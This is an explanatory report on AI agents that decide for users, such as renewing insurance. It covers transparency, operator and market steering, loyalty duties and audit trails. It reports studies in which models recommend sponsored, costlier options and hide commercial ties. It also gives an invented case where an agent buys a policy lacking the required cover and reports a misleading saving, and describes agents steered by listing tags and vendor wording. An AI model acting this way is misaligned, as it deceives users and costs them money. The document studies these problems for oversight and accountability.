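# Translucent AI systems inside software that decide for users: transparency, oversight and accountability

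## What are these systems, and what does "translucent" mean?

Many computer programs now send questions to an AI model and act on the answers. A travel app books the flight the model picked, a mail program deletes the messages the model sorted as junk, and a shopping assistant pays for an order. A model used this way is an embedded model. The program acts on the model's output for a user, who may be a person or a business. The operator is the company that builds the model into a product and offers that product to users. The model developer is the company that trained the model and usually runs it on its own servers. The counterparty is the shop, bank, website or person that the software deals with on the user's behalf.

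These systems are translucent, meaning people can see some layers of a decision but see others poorly or not at all. An operator can record the code that ran, the data sent to the model and the payment made. Sometimes the operator can also read text the model wrote while working toward its answer. But people can inspect only part of the computation that produced the choice.

### A coded rule and a model's choice

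Software has decided things for people for decades, mostly through coded rules. A programmer at an insurance comparison site might write `if price <= 400 and flood_cover == true`, followed by an instruction to keep the policy on the list. Anyone who can read that line knows what it will do with every policy, including those not yet sold. The same data give the same result each time, and if the rule is wrong, a programmer can trace the fault to a specific line.

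A model's choice has no such line. The program gives the model some text with an instruction such as "choose the policy that best fits this customer", and the model generates an answer. Nobody wrote down how much flood cover should count against forty pounds. That trade-off depends on billions of numerical parameters, set in training, and on the exact wording of the text. Listing the policies in a different order may change the answer, and many services add some randomness, so the same text can produce different answers. Operators accept this because a model can work from prose. The rule needs a field called `flood_cover`, and a policy document may offer only three paragraphs about storms, rivers and rising groundwater.

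In the simplest products, a programmer fixes the order of the steps and the model performs one of them. In an agent, the model also chooses the steps, such as which site to open, which form to complete and when to pay. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper from the forum of the UK's four digital regulators, describes the core of an agent as one or more models plus "scaffolding", the software that coordinates data going into and out of them. Tools, memory and an interface surround that core. On this account, a system that only looks things up is not an agent, because an agent has to plan and act in a loop.

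In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at one of two levels. Systems at one level suggest actions for a person to carry out, while those at the other complete a bounded task from start to finish once the user has authorised it. Four months later, Mills (2026) described firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and expected consumers to have their own agents soon. *The Mills Review* was written for the board of the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. In its consumer research, one in five UK adults were already open to AI making decisions for them.

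### A renewal that goes wrong

In this invented example, a user asks an assistant to renew a home insurance policy, keep the flood cover and pay at most £400. The old policy cost £410. The assistant buys a policy for £362 that has no flood cover, and reports "renewed, saved £48".

Real products are close to this. In March 2026 Aviva was about to become the first major UK insurer with an app on ChatGPT (Hughes, *Aviva to launch first UK ChatGPT insurance app*, 2026). By September AI agents could get real quotes directly from insurers' websites, so customers didn't have to find or install an insurer's app (Hughes, *AI leap allows insurer websites to quote directly to LLMs*, 2026). In early December MoneySuperMarket was bringing its insurance comparison service to OpenAI's personal agents (Visavadia, *MoneySuperMarket brings insurance price comparison to ChatGPT*, 2026), and Compare the Market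 was launching an open protocol for agents that help consumers shop for financial products (McGee, *Compare the Market launches AI agentic finance protocol*, 2026).

The chain of steps around a model call is the pipeline. In the invented renewal it runs like this:

1. A trigger starts the run. Here it is the user's request. It could as well be a calendar date a month before the old policy lapses, and then nobody need be watching when the run begins.
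2. The program collects data: the old policy, the user's address, and quotes from six insurers. Each quote consists of a price and a long policy document. Long texts cost more to process, so a piece of code shortens the documents.
3. It assembles the prompt, the text that will go to the model. This joins the user's request and the shortened quotes to the system prompt, a set of standing instructions which the operator wrote and the user normally does not see.
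4. It calls the model, which usually means sending the prompt to the model developer's servers and waiting for text to come back. The reply may include reasoning text, which a model writes while working towards an answer.
5. Code interprets the output. It looks for the fields it needs (insurer, policy number, price) and drops the rest. If the reply contained a sentence of doubt about flooding, this is where the sentence disappears.
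6. A coded check compares the price with the limit. 362 is less than 400, so the check passes. There is no check on flood cover, because the insurers supplied price as a number and cover as prose, and the operator left the prose to the model.
7. The program acts: it accepts the insurer's terms, pays, and lets the old policy lapse.
8. It reports to the user by filling in a template.

That report correctly subtracts £362 from £410 to get £48, but it compares a policy that covers floods with one that does not, and no step in the pipeline was designed to check for that difference.

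A person renewing by hand would at least have clicked past the page of exclusions, though they might not have read it. The DRCF calls the loss of such moments "bundling", in which an agent can gather personal data, compare products, accept terms, start a payment and send a confirmation "without the user experiencing each step as a separate decision". The trace, a time-ordered record of inputs, model calls, tool calls, approvals and results, remains afterwards if the operator kept it.

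### Three possible causes

At least three different faults could have produced this purchase.

- (a) The exclusion never reached the model. The code that shortened the policy documents cut the paragraph that ruled out flood damage, and the model chose sensibly from what was left.
- (b) The exclusion was in the prompt, and it counted for too little in the model's choice. A low price outweighed it.
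- (c) The system prompt favoured a partner insurer. It contained an instruction to prefer that company's policies whenever they came in under the user's limit, and the £362 policy was one of them.

The user sees the same screen in all three cases, but each needs a different fix. The cut text requires a correction to the operator's code, the misjudged exclusion requires a better prompt or a different model, and the partner instruction requires a change in how the operator makes money. The causes can also combine. For example, a mild preference for the partner might have changed the choice only because the model already gave flood cover too little weight.

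The partner instruction is already a concern for regulators. People the DRCF consulted pointed out that undisclosed partnerships, or business models based on advertising or data extraction, may lead an operator to tune an agent to serve the operator's own objectives. They were also concerned that counterparties may start designing their websites to present offers in ways that appeal to agents. Firms could then end up competing on that appeal instead of on product or price.

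One more coded check would have stopped the purchase whatever the cause, if insurers supplied flood cover as a separate, reliable field. A bad outcome can therefore sometimes be prevented without knowing its cause, but the cause must be known to correct the right component and to decide who should answer for the loss.

### Who can see which layer

How much a person can find out about the renewal depends on their role. The table covers a common arrangement, in which the operator rents the model over the internet and keeps its own code private. The auditor is an outsider whom the operator, a customer or an authority has asked to examine the system.

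| Layer | User | Operator | Model developer | Auditor | Counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and limits | Yes | Yes | If the prompt includes them | If the operator shares them | No |
| Pipeline code and checks | No | Yes | No | If the operator shares them | No |
| System prompt and full prompt | Rarely | Yes | Yes, while it keeps them | If the operator shares them | Only its own quote |
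| Output and reasoning text | What the app displays | Output yes, reasoning text sometimes | Yes, while it keeps them | If either company shares them | No |
| Computation inside the model | No | No | Has the numbers, can read them in part | Rarely | No |
| Purchase and payment | Yes | Yes | Not usually | If the operator shares the records | Yes |

An operator that runs a downloadable model on its own machines takes over most of what is in the developer's column. What is in the auditor's column depends almost entirely on whether other people are willing to cooperate or can be legally compelled to. The user has the least information about the middle of the process but bears the loss if the house floods.

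### Why some layers stay dark

*Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) defines opacity as the quality of being difficult to understand or explain, and separates three sources of it. Proprietary opacity arises when an owner keeps a system's workings secret to protect an investment. Chesterman's example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to offend again. A Wisconsin judge cited its scores to justify sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program had produced the scores, because the company behind it regards the algorithm as a trade secret. Complex opacity arises when many people have added to a system over time and understanding it takes specialist skill. Natural opacity arises when a system learns its behaviour from data instead of following steps that someone wrote. For example, the programmers of AlphaGo,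 which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not explain how it developed its strategies.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A court can order an owner to disclose information, and experts can analyze a complicated system, but neither remedy helps much with natural opacity.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, had earlier distinguished nearly the same three kinds of opacity as Chesterman: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they work. They differ usefully on the second kind, which for Chesterman depends on the system's complexity and for Burrell on the reader's technical knowledge. A hundred lines of tidy code would be opaque in Burrell's sense to most insurance customers, even though hardly any programmer would find them complex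 enough to be opaque in Chesterman's.

The three causes in the renewal fit these kinds fairly well. The partner instruction is a secret that the operator could publish tomorrow, although the fit is imperfect because publishing it would show that it was in the prompt but not whether it affected the outcome. The cut exclusion is somewhere in a large body of code, where a competent engineer with a good trace could probably find it. The misjudged exclusion is a case of natural opacity. Chesterman wrote in 2020 that deep learning methods may be impossible to explain in a way that humans can comprehend. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's behaviour through its internal computation, have since been able to read parts of that computation, which is one reason to call these systems translucent instead of opaque.

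Not every decision needs a visible process. Chesterman notes that medicine accepts treatments that work in trials even when nobody knows how they work, whereas the legitimacy of a court's judgment depends on the reasons it gives. Renewing home insurance seems closer to the medical case, since few customers want a reasoned judgment when what they need is flood cover. Yet Chesterman also warns that opacity can hide impermissible reasons. An outcome test is not quite enough, because many users would object to the partner instruction even in a year when the partner's policy happened to be the best on offer.

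### Transparency, explanation, oversight, accountability

People ask for four things when they want to know more about such decisions, and the words for them tend to run together.

The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* defines transparency as the degree to which users know that a model had a part in a decision and can understand how and why the system reached it. Users often don't know that a model was involved. The chapter cites a 2015 study in which 62 percent of the Facebook users studied were unaware that Facebook curated their feeds automatically. *The AI Transparency Cycle* (2023), from the German internet research institute HIIG, defines transparency as what a person can perceive, comprehend and act on. Too much information, sent to the wrong recipient, can therefore reduce transparency. The insurance customer would learn less from a complete trace than from one sentence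 stating that the new policy excludes floods.

An explanation is narrower, because it covers only why this run ended in this choice. "It was the cheapest policy under £400" could be an explanation, or it could be a mere justification, which is a reason that makes the choice look sensible but played no part in producing it.

Oversight is a person's power to check, change, stop or reverse what the system does. The DRCF says the purpose of oversight is to keep the final authority over important choices with a human. A user who hears about the purchase after the payment has some transparency but no oversight, unless the contract allows cancellation.

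Accountability is the term people use most loosely; the textbook chapter counts oversight as part of it. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compares the concept in its popular use to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a stricter definition. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a specific forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars have disputed whether the threat of consequences belongs in the definition. Bovens thinks it does, since without it the actor is only volunteering information, but prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries get results without the power to punish anyone. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, also by Bovens, distinguishes this mechanism from accountability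 as a virtue, where the word is used to praise an organisation that behaves responsibly.

Bovens had European officials in mind, but his definition also fits companies fairly well. The operator or the model developer can be the actor, but the insurance assistant cannot, because it has no conduct to justify and nothing to lose. If the operator published all its code and prompts, it would be very transparent but, on Bovens's view, still not accountable, because nobody in particular would have to look and the operator would not have to answer. The customer who lost the flood cover needs a body that can demand an answer and impose consequences for a bad one. Such a body does not always exist. About 26 percent of people in the research behind the Mills Review trusted general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, and Mills found limited awareness that the formal routes to recourse would not apply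 to that advice.

### The word "translucent"

Thomas Erickson and Wendy Kellogg introduced "social translucence" in 2000 as an approach to designing software through which groups of people communicate. Such software should promote visibility, awareness and accountability, according to the summary of their paper in AcaWiki's *Social translucence*. Their usual example is a door that hits people in the corridor behind it. A sign asking for care does little, but a glass pane works because whoever pushes the door can see a person there, knows that it is rude to hit people, and knows that the person can see who is pushing. Accountability here means the social pressure that comes from this mutual knowledge, which is much weaker than the duty Bovens describes.

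Erickson and Kellogg preferred "translucence" to "transparence" because privacy and visibility conflict, so they treated partial visibility as a design goal. Their reasoning partly applies to embedded models, since an insurer that could read the user's £400 ceiling would have less reason to quote £362. The rest of the opacity in these systems comes from commercial secrecy, complexity, or limits on what anyone yet knows how to interpret. Roger's *The Translucent Thoughts hypotheses and their implications* also uses the word, for the idea that future AI systems will solve complex tasks by writing out their thinking in English.

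"Translucent" is a descriptive term, not a legal category or technical standard, and it sets no threshold for a product to meet. For example, two insurance assistants can both be translucent even if one operator keeps every prompt for six years and the other deletes them overnight.

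## What are users told, and what is kept from them?

The insurance customer in the example saw only "renewed, saved £48" on the screen. Most real products show more, and their makers also publish documents about how the products work and how safe they are. But neither the screens nor the documents reveal much about the middle of the pipeline, where the renewal went wrong.

### What companies publish

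*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to be available to anyone, usable without programming, suited to general tasks, and able to make at least three tool calls on its own. The product or its developer also had to be prominent, for example through 10,000 online searches or a billion-dollar valuation. The final set included 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Seven annotators filled in 45 fields per product from websites, documentation, papers and demos. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

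Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, and the annotators found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 products. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with all eight fields filled, while Manus and Moonshot AI had one each. Only four products (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) came with a safety evaluation of the agent, as distinct from the model inside it. A report on the model alone would not have helped the insurance customer much, because it would not cover the code that shortened the policy documents or the system prompt that favoured a partner.

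Nearly all the products depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a quirk in one family can appear in many products. For 21 of the 30 products, the annotators found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI.

The annotators did not test any of the products. An empty field means they found nothing public, and a company may well have run evaluations it has not published. The Index also describes the market at the end of 2025 and leaves out products built for a single domain, such as the insurance assistant.

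A separate index grades the companies that train the models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The 2025 edition was a harder test, so the drop in scores doesn't necessarily show a collapse in transparency. Fifty-five of its indicators were new, only nine carried over unchanged, and the team deliberately made several of the old ones stricter. Much of the 2024 rise came from companies publishing new information in reports that the team had asked them to write. There are still signs that companies became less open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, states that 30 percent of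 contacted companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although its total score was among the highest.

Two of the new indicators directly concern what users can see. One measures whether the developer discloses its default system prompt for at least one of its products or channels, and the other whether end users can read the reasoning text. Both belong to a group of four indicators on model behaviour. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM got full marks on these four, and the average score was 67 percent, compared with 15 percent for the properties of training data.

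That is fairly good news about model developers, but it doesn't help the insurance customer. The assistant's operator writes its own system prompt, and neither index grades it. Developers that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher than the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that business buyers take on a model's risks and therefore ask for documentation, which ordinary consumers have less use for. If so, the operator may receive a good deal of information about the model, but nothing obliges it to pass any of this on.

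### What appears on the screen

A typical agent shows some combination of a list of its steps, a summary of its reasoning, links to sources and a final report. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 products displayed detailed action traces and reasoning text. Another six summarised the reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls. Twelve offered no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. For many of the business platforms, the annotators could not tell from public information whether anyone could monitor individual runs.

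ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet browser differ in how much control they give users. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. When OpenAI launched it in July 2025, the company said the agent narrated its actions on screen and that users could interrupt it or take over. The agent asks for approval at sensitive points such as a checkout, and it has a mode for watching critical actions live. OpenAI's consumer products have generally shown a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Staufer and colleagues recorded that Comet carried on by itself once the user had typed a request, with no easy way to steer it before it finished. They found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no outside testing.

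If the insurance assistant's screen had shown as much as the better of these, the customer could have watched the assistant visit six insurers, read that it was "comparing price and cover", and followed a link to the chosen policy. That would have been a real improvement, because the link leads to the exclusion, but four pieces of evidence would still have been missing.

- The system prompt. It contains the partner instruction, if there is one.
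- The text that the model received. A source link opens the insurer's full document as it stands today, whereas the model read a shortened copy. A customer who finds the flood exclusion behind the link may conclude that the model ignored it, when the operator's code had cut it out.
- The rejected options. Without the other five quotes, nobody can tell whether £362 was a good price or whether £371 would have bought a policy with flood cover.
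- The model version. An operator can switch to a newer model overnight, and the same request may then lead to a different purchase.

Whether the summary of the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the choice, is a question that needs separate evidence.

### How an operator can steer the choice

Experiments from 2026 show that an operator can easily tune an agent to benefit the operator, as people the DRCF consulted had feared.

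Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up a flight-booking assistant whose owner earns a commission from certain airlines. The system prompt suggested that the model prioritise those airlines, but was worded so that the model could decline. A user then asked the assistant to recommend either a cheaper, unsponsored flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers tested 23 models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of settings. They picked the sponsored airlines at random in each trial so that a model's preference for a brand could not explain the result.

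Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, models recommended it 64 percent of the time to users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49 percent of the time to those whose messages suggested a disadvantaged one. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74 and 27 percent. Users in either group would have no way of knowing that the other group got different advice.

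Further scenarios tested what the models told users about the sponsorship. When a user asked to buy from a particular unsponsored company, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so roughly nine times in ten. The models rarely lied about facts, but they often failed to disclose the commercial tie. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had resisted the sponsor best when choosing flights, was among the worst at disclosure, failing 98 percent of the time.

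These conversations were simulated, and the models have since had successors, so the percentages may not describe products on sale today. The variation between models seems likely to last, though. The same mild sentence in a system prompt had a small effect on one model and a large effect on another, so an operator that publishes its prompt has still not told users how much the prompt affects the model.

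A hidden instruction can cost the user money without mentioning a sponsor. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested a shopping agent with a system prompt stating that the user does not want to be "pinged unless truly necessary" and that stopping at a recommendation means the task is "NOT completed". This wording favours no particular seller, but it pushes the agent to buy something, which benefits any operator that earns a fee per sale. An assistant's choice of questions can also steer the user. An insurance assistant that asks how much the customer wants to save, but not how near the house is to a river, tilts the search towards price and away from flood risk. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of steering with synthetic shoppers.

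Users have at least one easy defence against sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user prompt of about thirty tokens, perhaps twenty words, defeated them in twelve models. A table presumably makes it hard to leave out the cheaper option or its price. The defence only works if someone reads the table before the agent pays, and there may be nobody to read it when a calendar date triggers a renewal.

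### How the market can steer it

An AI agent can also choose badly when its operator is honest, because models respond to how sellers and platforms present their offers. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to measure this. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, taken from real Amazon listings in categories such as staplers and toothpaste. The researchers shuffled the products' positions, attached tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, and varied the prices, ratings and review counts. An AI agent then bought one item from the page. Because the positions and tags were random, differences in product quality can't explain their effects on what the agent bought.

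To separate the influences, they fitted a standard model of choice. Each product j gets a score U_j, which adds up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews, along with a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent buys it is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8)]

A tag that adds b to a product's score multiplies its odds of selection by exp(b). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Sponsored" tag had b = −0.135, which multiplies the odds by 0.87. The table shows how this and other changes affect a product that the agent would otherwise buy 10 percent of the time.

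| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The same equation implies that a seller whose product carried the platform's "Overall Pick" endorsement could charge 92 percent more and keep the same chance of selection by Claude Sonnet 4. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure was 138 percent. A platform that sells or trades such endorsements would have a powerful way to steer agents, and the agents' operators might not know.

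Position also affected the models' choices. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned heavily towards the first column while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row could raise its chance of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4 about fivefold, from 4.5 percent. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Replacing the web page with a plain ranked list of data, which is closer to what an insurance assistant would receive, didn't help either. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from preview to official release, the model's preference flipped from the bottom row to the top. Users who can't see the model version can't notice such a change.

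Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The new description had no significant effect in three quarters of the cases. In the remaining quarter, the product's market share rose sharply, by up to 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover.

Somewhat reassuringly, the newest models tested in the same experiments almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand. Explicit limits seem to hold when the relevant fact is plainly visible on the page, and the steering happens in the choices the user leaves open. Flood cover in the renewal was also an explicit instruction, but the relevant fact was buried in prose.

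The shop had no product detail pages and no sellers who could reply. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) added sellers in a simulated market from Microsoft, where some agents act for customers and others for businesses such as restaurants and contractors. The agents search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models were severely biased towards the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A customer whose agent reported "booked a contractor with free parking" would not learn that the agent chose that contractor for answering first.

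Agents choose tools partly by reading descriptions that the tools' providers write, and *Advertising to Agents* (2026) measures how the wording of these descriptions affects the choice. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies tool servers that deliver advertisements to the agent itself. Users may never see these advertisements.

### Should the software owe its user loyalty?

One response is to change what the operator owes the user, instead of asking the user to watch more closely. A lawyer or trustee has a duty of loyalty, which means putting the client's interests ahead of their own and avoiding or disclosing conflicts of interest. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2016) proposed that online companies that gather extensive data about people should owe them similar duties. *AI Loyalty* (Aguirre et al., 2020) applied the idea to AI assistants. It calls a system loyal to the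 degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones transparent and prioritise the user's interests.

The case for a loyalty duty is stronger for agents than for search engines or feeds. A search engine's user still picks from a list, but the insurance customer handed over the choice, the payment and the acceptance of terms, which looks much more like hiring a broker than browsing. The flight experiment also suggests what a loyalty duty might require. Wu and colleagues derived their scenarios partly from rules of cooperative conversation and partly from US advertising regulation, and the resulting requirements are specific enough to test. An agent would have to recommend the cheaper of two equal products, mention the sponsorship and not hide flaws.

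The best-known objection, raised by Lina Khan and David Pozen in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), is that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a firm that earns its money from advertising cannot easily put its users first. They also feared that a duty of loyalty would make a dominant company seem less threatening and so reduce the pressure for structural reform. Operators of comparison services could instead object that commissions pay for services customers use free of charge, and that a strict ban would probably end some of them. A narrower rule could allow commissions as long as they don't affect the ranking, but somebody would have to check that they don't.

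Loyalty is also hard to define when a user's interests conflict. The customer wanted a low price and flood cover, and an assistant could plausibly serve either one at the expense of the other. A perfectly loyal agent might also mislead insurers on its user's behalf, which no regulator would want. A duty of loyalty would forbid the partner instruction, but it would not cover the Magentic market, where the operator betrayed nobody when its agent took the first offer. A duty of care, which requires competent testing, fits that case better.

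On balance, the proposal seems right for paid preferences that the operator itself writes into a system, where the conflict is clear and the operator can remove the instruction. It is much less clear how anyone would detect a breach.

### Does more disclosure help?

The usual alternative is to let operators do as they like so long as they disclose it. In *Seeing without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) criticised the assumption behind this, that people who can see inside a system will understand it and can then hold it to account. They argue that each step can fail, because people may not understand what they see or may have no power to act on it. Disclosure can also hide what matters among details, and it makes individuals responsible for policing the system. Systems also change, so a disclosure may describe an outdated version. They suggest examining the people, companies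 and code together, since no single component explains the system.

Much of this applies to publishing a system prompt, which the insurance customer could do little with. It is a less convincing argument against disclosing a plain fact, such as the missing flood cover, which the customer could act on right away.

Experiments suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this. The estimators partly allowed for the conflict, but not enough, and they did worse than people who hadn't been told about it. It is not known whether operators would respond the same way, though a company that has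 published its commissions may well feel freer to pursue them.

Users may not notice when a chatbot's answers contain advertising. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) put personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's answers, which lowered the model's performance by only about 2 percent on certain benchmarks. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and even preferred the answers that concealed them. *Selective Elicitation* summarises two preregistered experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a chatbot actively promoting sponsored eBooks led substantially more people to select them than ordinary placement in search results did. Yet when the researchers offered participants a choice between keeping the book and taking a dollar, they found no significant drop in the share who kept it. This suggests that a chatbot can steer people without leaving them measurably worse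 off, at least when they are choosing one cheap book.

Labels also influence the agents that read them. In the mock shop, agents penalised anything tagged "Sponsored" and favoured anything with a platform endorsement. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) infers that agents may discount honest advertising labels while amplifying signals that merely look organic. Sellers would then gain by moving money from labelled to unlabelled promotion. The paper also notes that a response can be accurate, balanced and unbiased and still steer the user towards what is profitable.

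None of these experiments tested an agent's activity screen, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether a more detailed one improves people's judgement. That evidence favours showing a few facts about the result before payment, rather than a longer account of the process.

### What the customer could notice

Suppose cause (c) was the true one, and the assistant bought the £362 policy because its system prompt favoured a partner. The bare message would give the customer no sign of this. A list of steps would show visits to six insurers, as it would if the prompt had been neutral. The summary might read "chose a policy well under your limit", which is true. If the operator's terms mention that it "may receive commission from some providers", the customer learns that a conflict is possible, but not that it affected this purchase.

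Seeing the rejected quotes would help the customer most. If another insurer offered flood cover for £371, the customer could see that the assistant had rejected a better policy. That is enough for a complaint, but it doesn't show why the assistant rejected it, because a shortened document or a badly weighed exclusion would produce the same list. If the partner happened to be cheapest, even the full list would give the customer no reason for suspicion.

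Repeated purchases give a customer slightly more evidence of an instruction to favor the partner. Suppose, for illustration, that the model would pick the partner in 50 of 100 runs without the instruction and in 83 of 100 with it, the rate at which Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight. One purchase from the partner then multiplies the odds that the instruction exists by 83/50, or about 1.7. Four in a row multiply them by about 7.6, assuming that the runs are independent. A customer who renews once a year would need four years to collect that much evidence, while the operator could find out whether the instruction exists by opening one file.

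## What can the records of a decision prove?

An operator investigating the bad renewal would start with the trace. A good trace can show that code removed the flood exclusion or that the prompt favoured a partner. It is much weaker evidence of why the model chose as it did, and it proves little if an engineer could have edited it after the complaint arrived.

### A trace of the renewal

This invented trace is on the generous side.

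| Entry | Time | Event | Recorded content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:02 | Request | Renew home insurance, keep flood cover, pay at most £400 |
| 2 | 09:00:06 | Documents fetched | Old policy (£410) and six quotes, with a full copy of each policy document |
| 3 | 09:00:08 | Documents shortened | The shortened text of each document, and the version of the code |
| 4 | 09:00:09 | Model call | The full prompt, including the system prompt; model version and settings |
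| 5 | 09:00:17 | Model output | The complete reply, before any code drops part of it |
| 6 | 09:00:17 | Price check | 362 is less than 400: pass |
| 7 | 09:00:19 | Purchase | Policy number, terms accepted, £362 paid; approval: none |
| 8 | 09:00:20 | Report | "Renewed, saved £48" |

The investigator can find cause (a), the missing exclusion, by comparing entries 2 and 3. The insurer's document contains the paragraph on flood damage and the shortened text does not. Entry 3 alone would not reveal the omission, because the shortened text looks like a policy that never mentions floods. The investigator can find cause (c), the partner instruction, in entry 4 if the operator stored the whole system prompt. If the log holds only the name of a prompt template, the investigator can't tell from it what the prompt contained once someone has edited the template.

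No entry shows cause (b), the misjudged exclusion. Entry 4 would show the exclusion in the prompt and entry 5 would show the choice, but the operator's code cannot record how the exclusion was weighed, because that happened inside the model. Reasoning text in entry 5 might mention floods, but it may not match what produced the choice. The investigator can therefore identify (b) only by eliminating the alternatives, which requires a complete trace. If entry 4 contains both the exclusion and the partner instruction, the trace fits (b), (c) and a mixture of the two equally well.

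Some of the evidence lies outside the run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was live, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the release and whether anyone applied an emergency fix. Companies often scatter these facts across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes a single tamper-evident ledger that stores approvals and waivers with the technical records. For the insurance assistant, such a ledger could identify the manager who approved the partner instruction, a detail that the trace of one run would not include.

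Ordinary logs of single runs have gaps too. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Shah and Kathrotia also report that in one test suite, programs that condense an agent's history to save space kept on average only 17 percent of the user's constraints. In a longer run, the instruction "keep the flood cover" could disappear this way before the model chose a policy, and a log of tool calls would not show the loss.

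They built software that records each such transfer of text and tested it on 240 runs, planting faults in half of them. By working backwards through the records, they found the exact faulty step in 98.3 percent of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7 percent using only a log of tool calls. They had designed the records to reveal these kinds of faults, so the result is close to a best case.

### What a verdict needs

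Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what an audit needs before it can reach a defensible verdict. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit and c is the context in which it happened. The finding ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated rule π. r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record from alteration. In the renewal, s is the purchase of the £362 policy, and c includes the £400 limit and the lack of any approval. Each part of the verdict depends on a separate condition, and an insurance log could fail to meet any of them.

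| Part | Condition | How the insurance log could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | It notes a purchase but not which policy |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | It leaves out a first attempt that a check blocked |
| ν | Policy checkability | No field holds the new policy's flood cover |
| r | Responsibility attribution | Nothing links the payment to the model call behind it |
| σ | Evidence integrity | An engineer can edit old entries unnoticed |

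Nian and colleagues measure whether evidence exists (coverage) and how good it is (fidelity) separately. Suppose a run contains six relevant actions and the log has an entry for each, but every entry holds only one of the five fields needed to reconstruct the action. Coverage is then 6/6, or 100 percent, while fidelity is 1/5, or 20 percent. A dashboard that counts logged events would show the full coverage but not the missing fields.

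They argue informally that an audit needs all five conditions, but they don't prove that the list is complete or say how high coverage or fidelity should be for a particular product.

### How one missing field defeats a rule

Checking a log against a rule can show compliance, show a violation, or leave the question undecidable (written ⊥). The main formal claim in *Auditable Agents* is that the result is undecidable if the rule requires a field that no relevant entry contains, however much else the operator logged.

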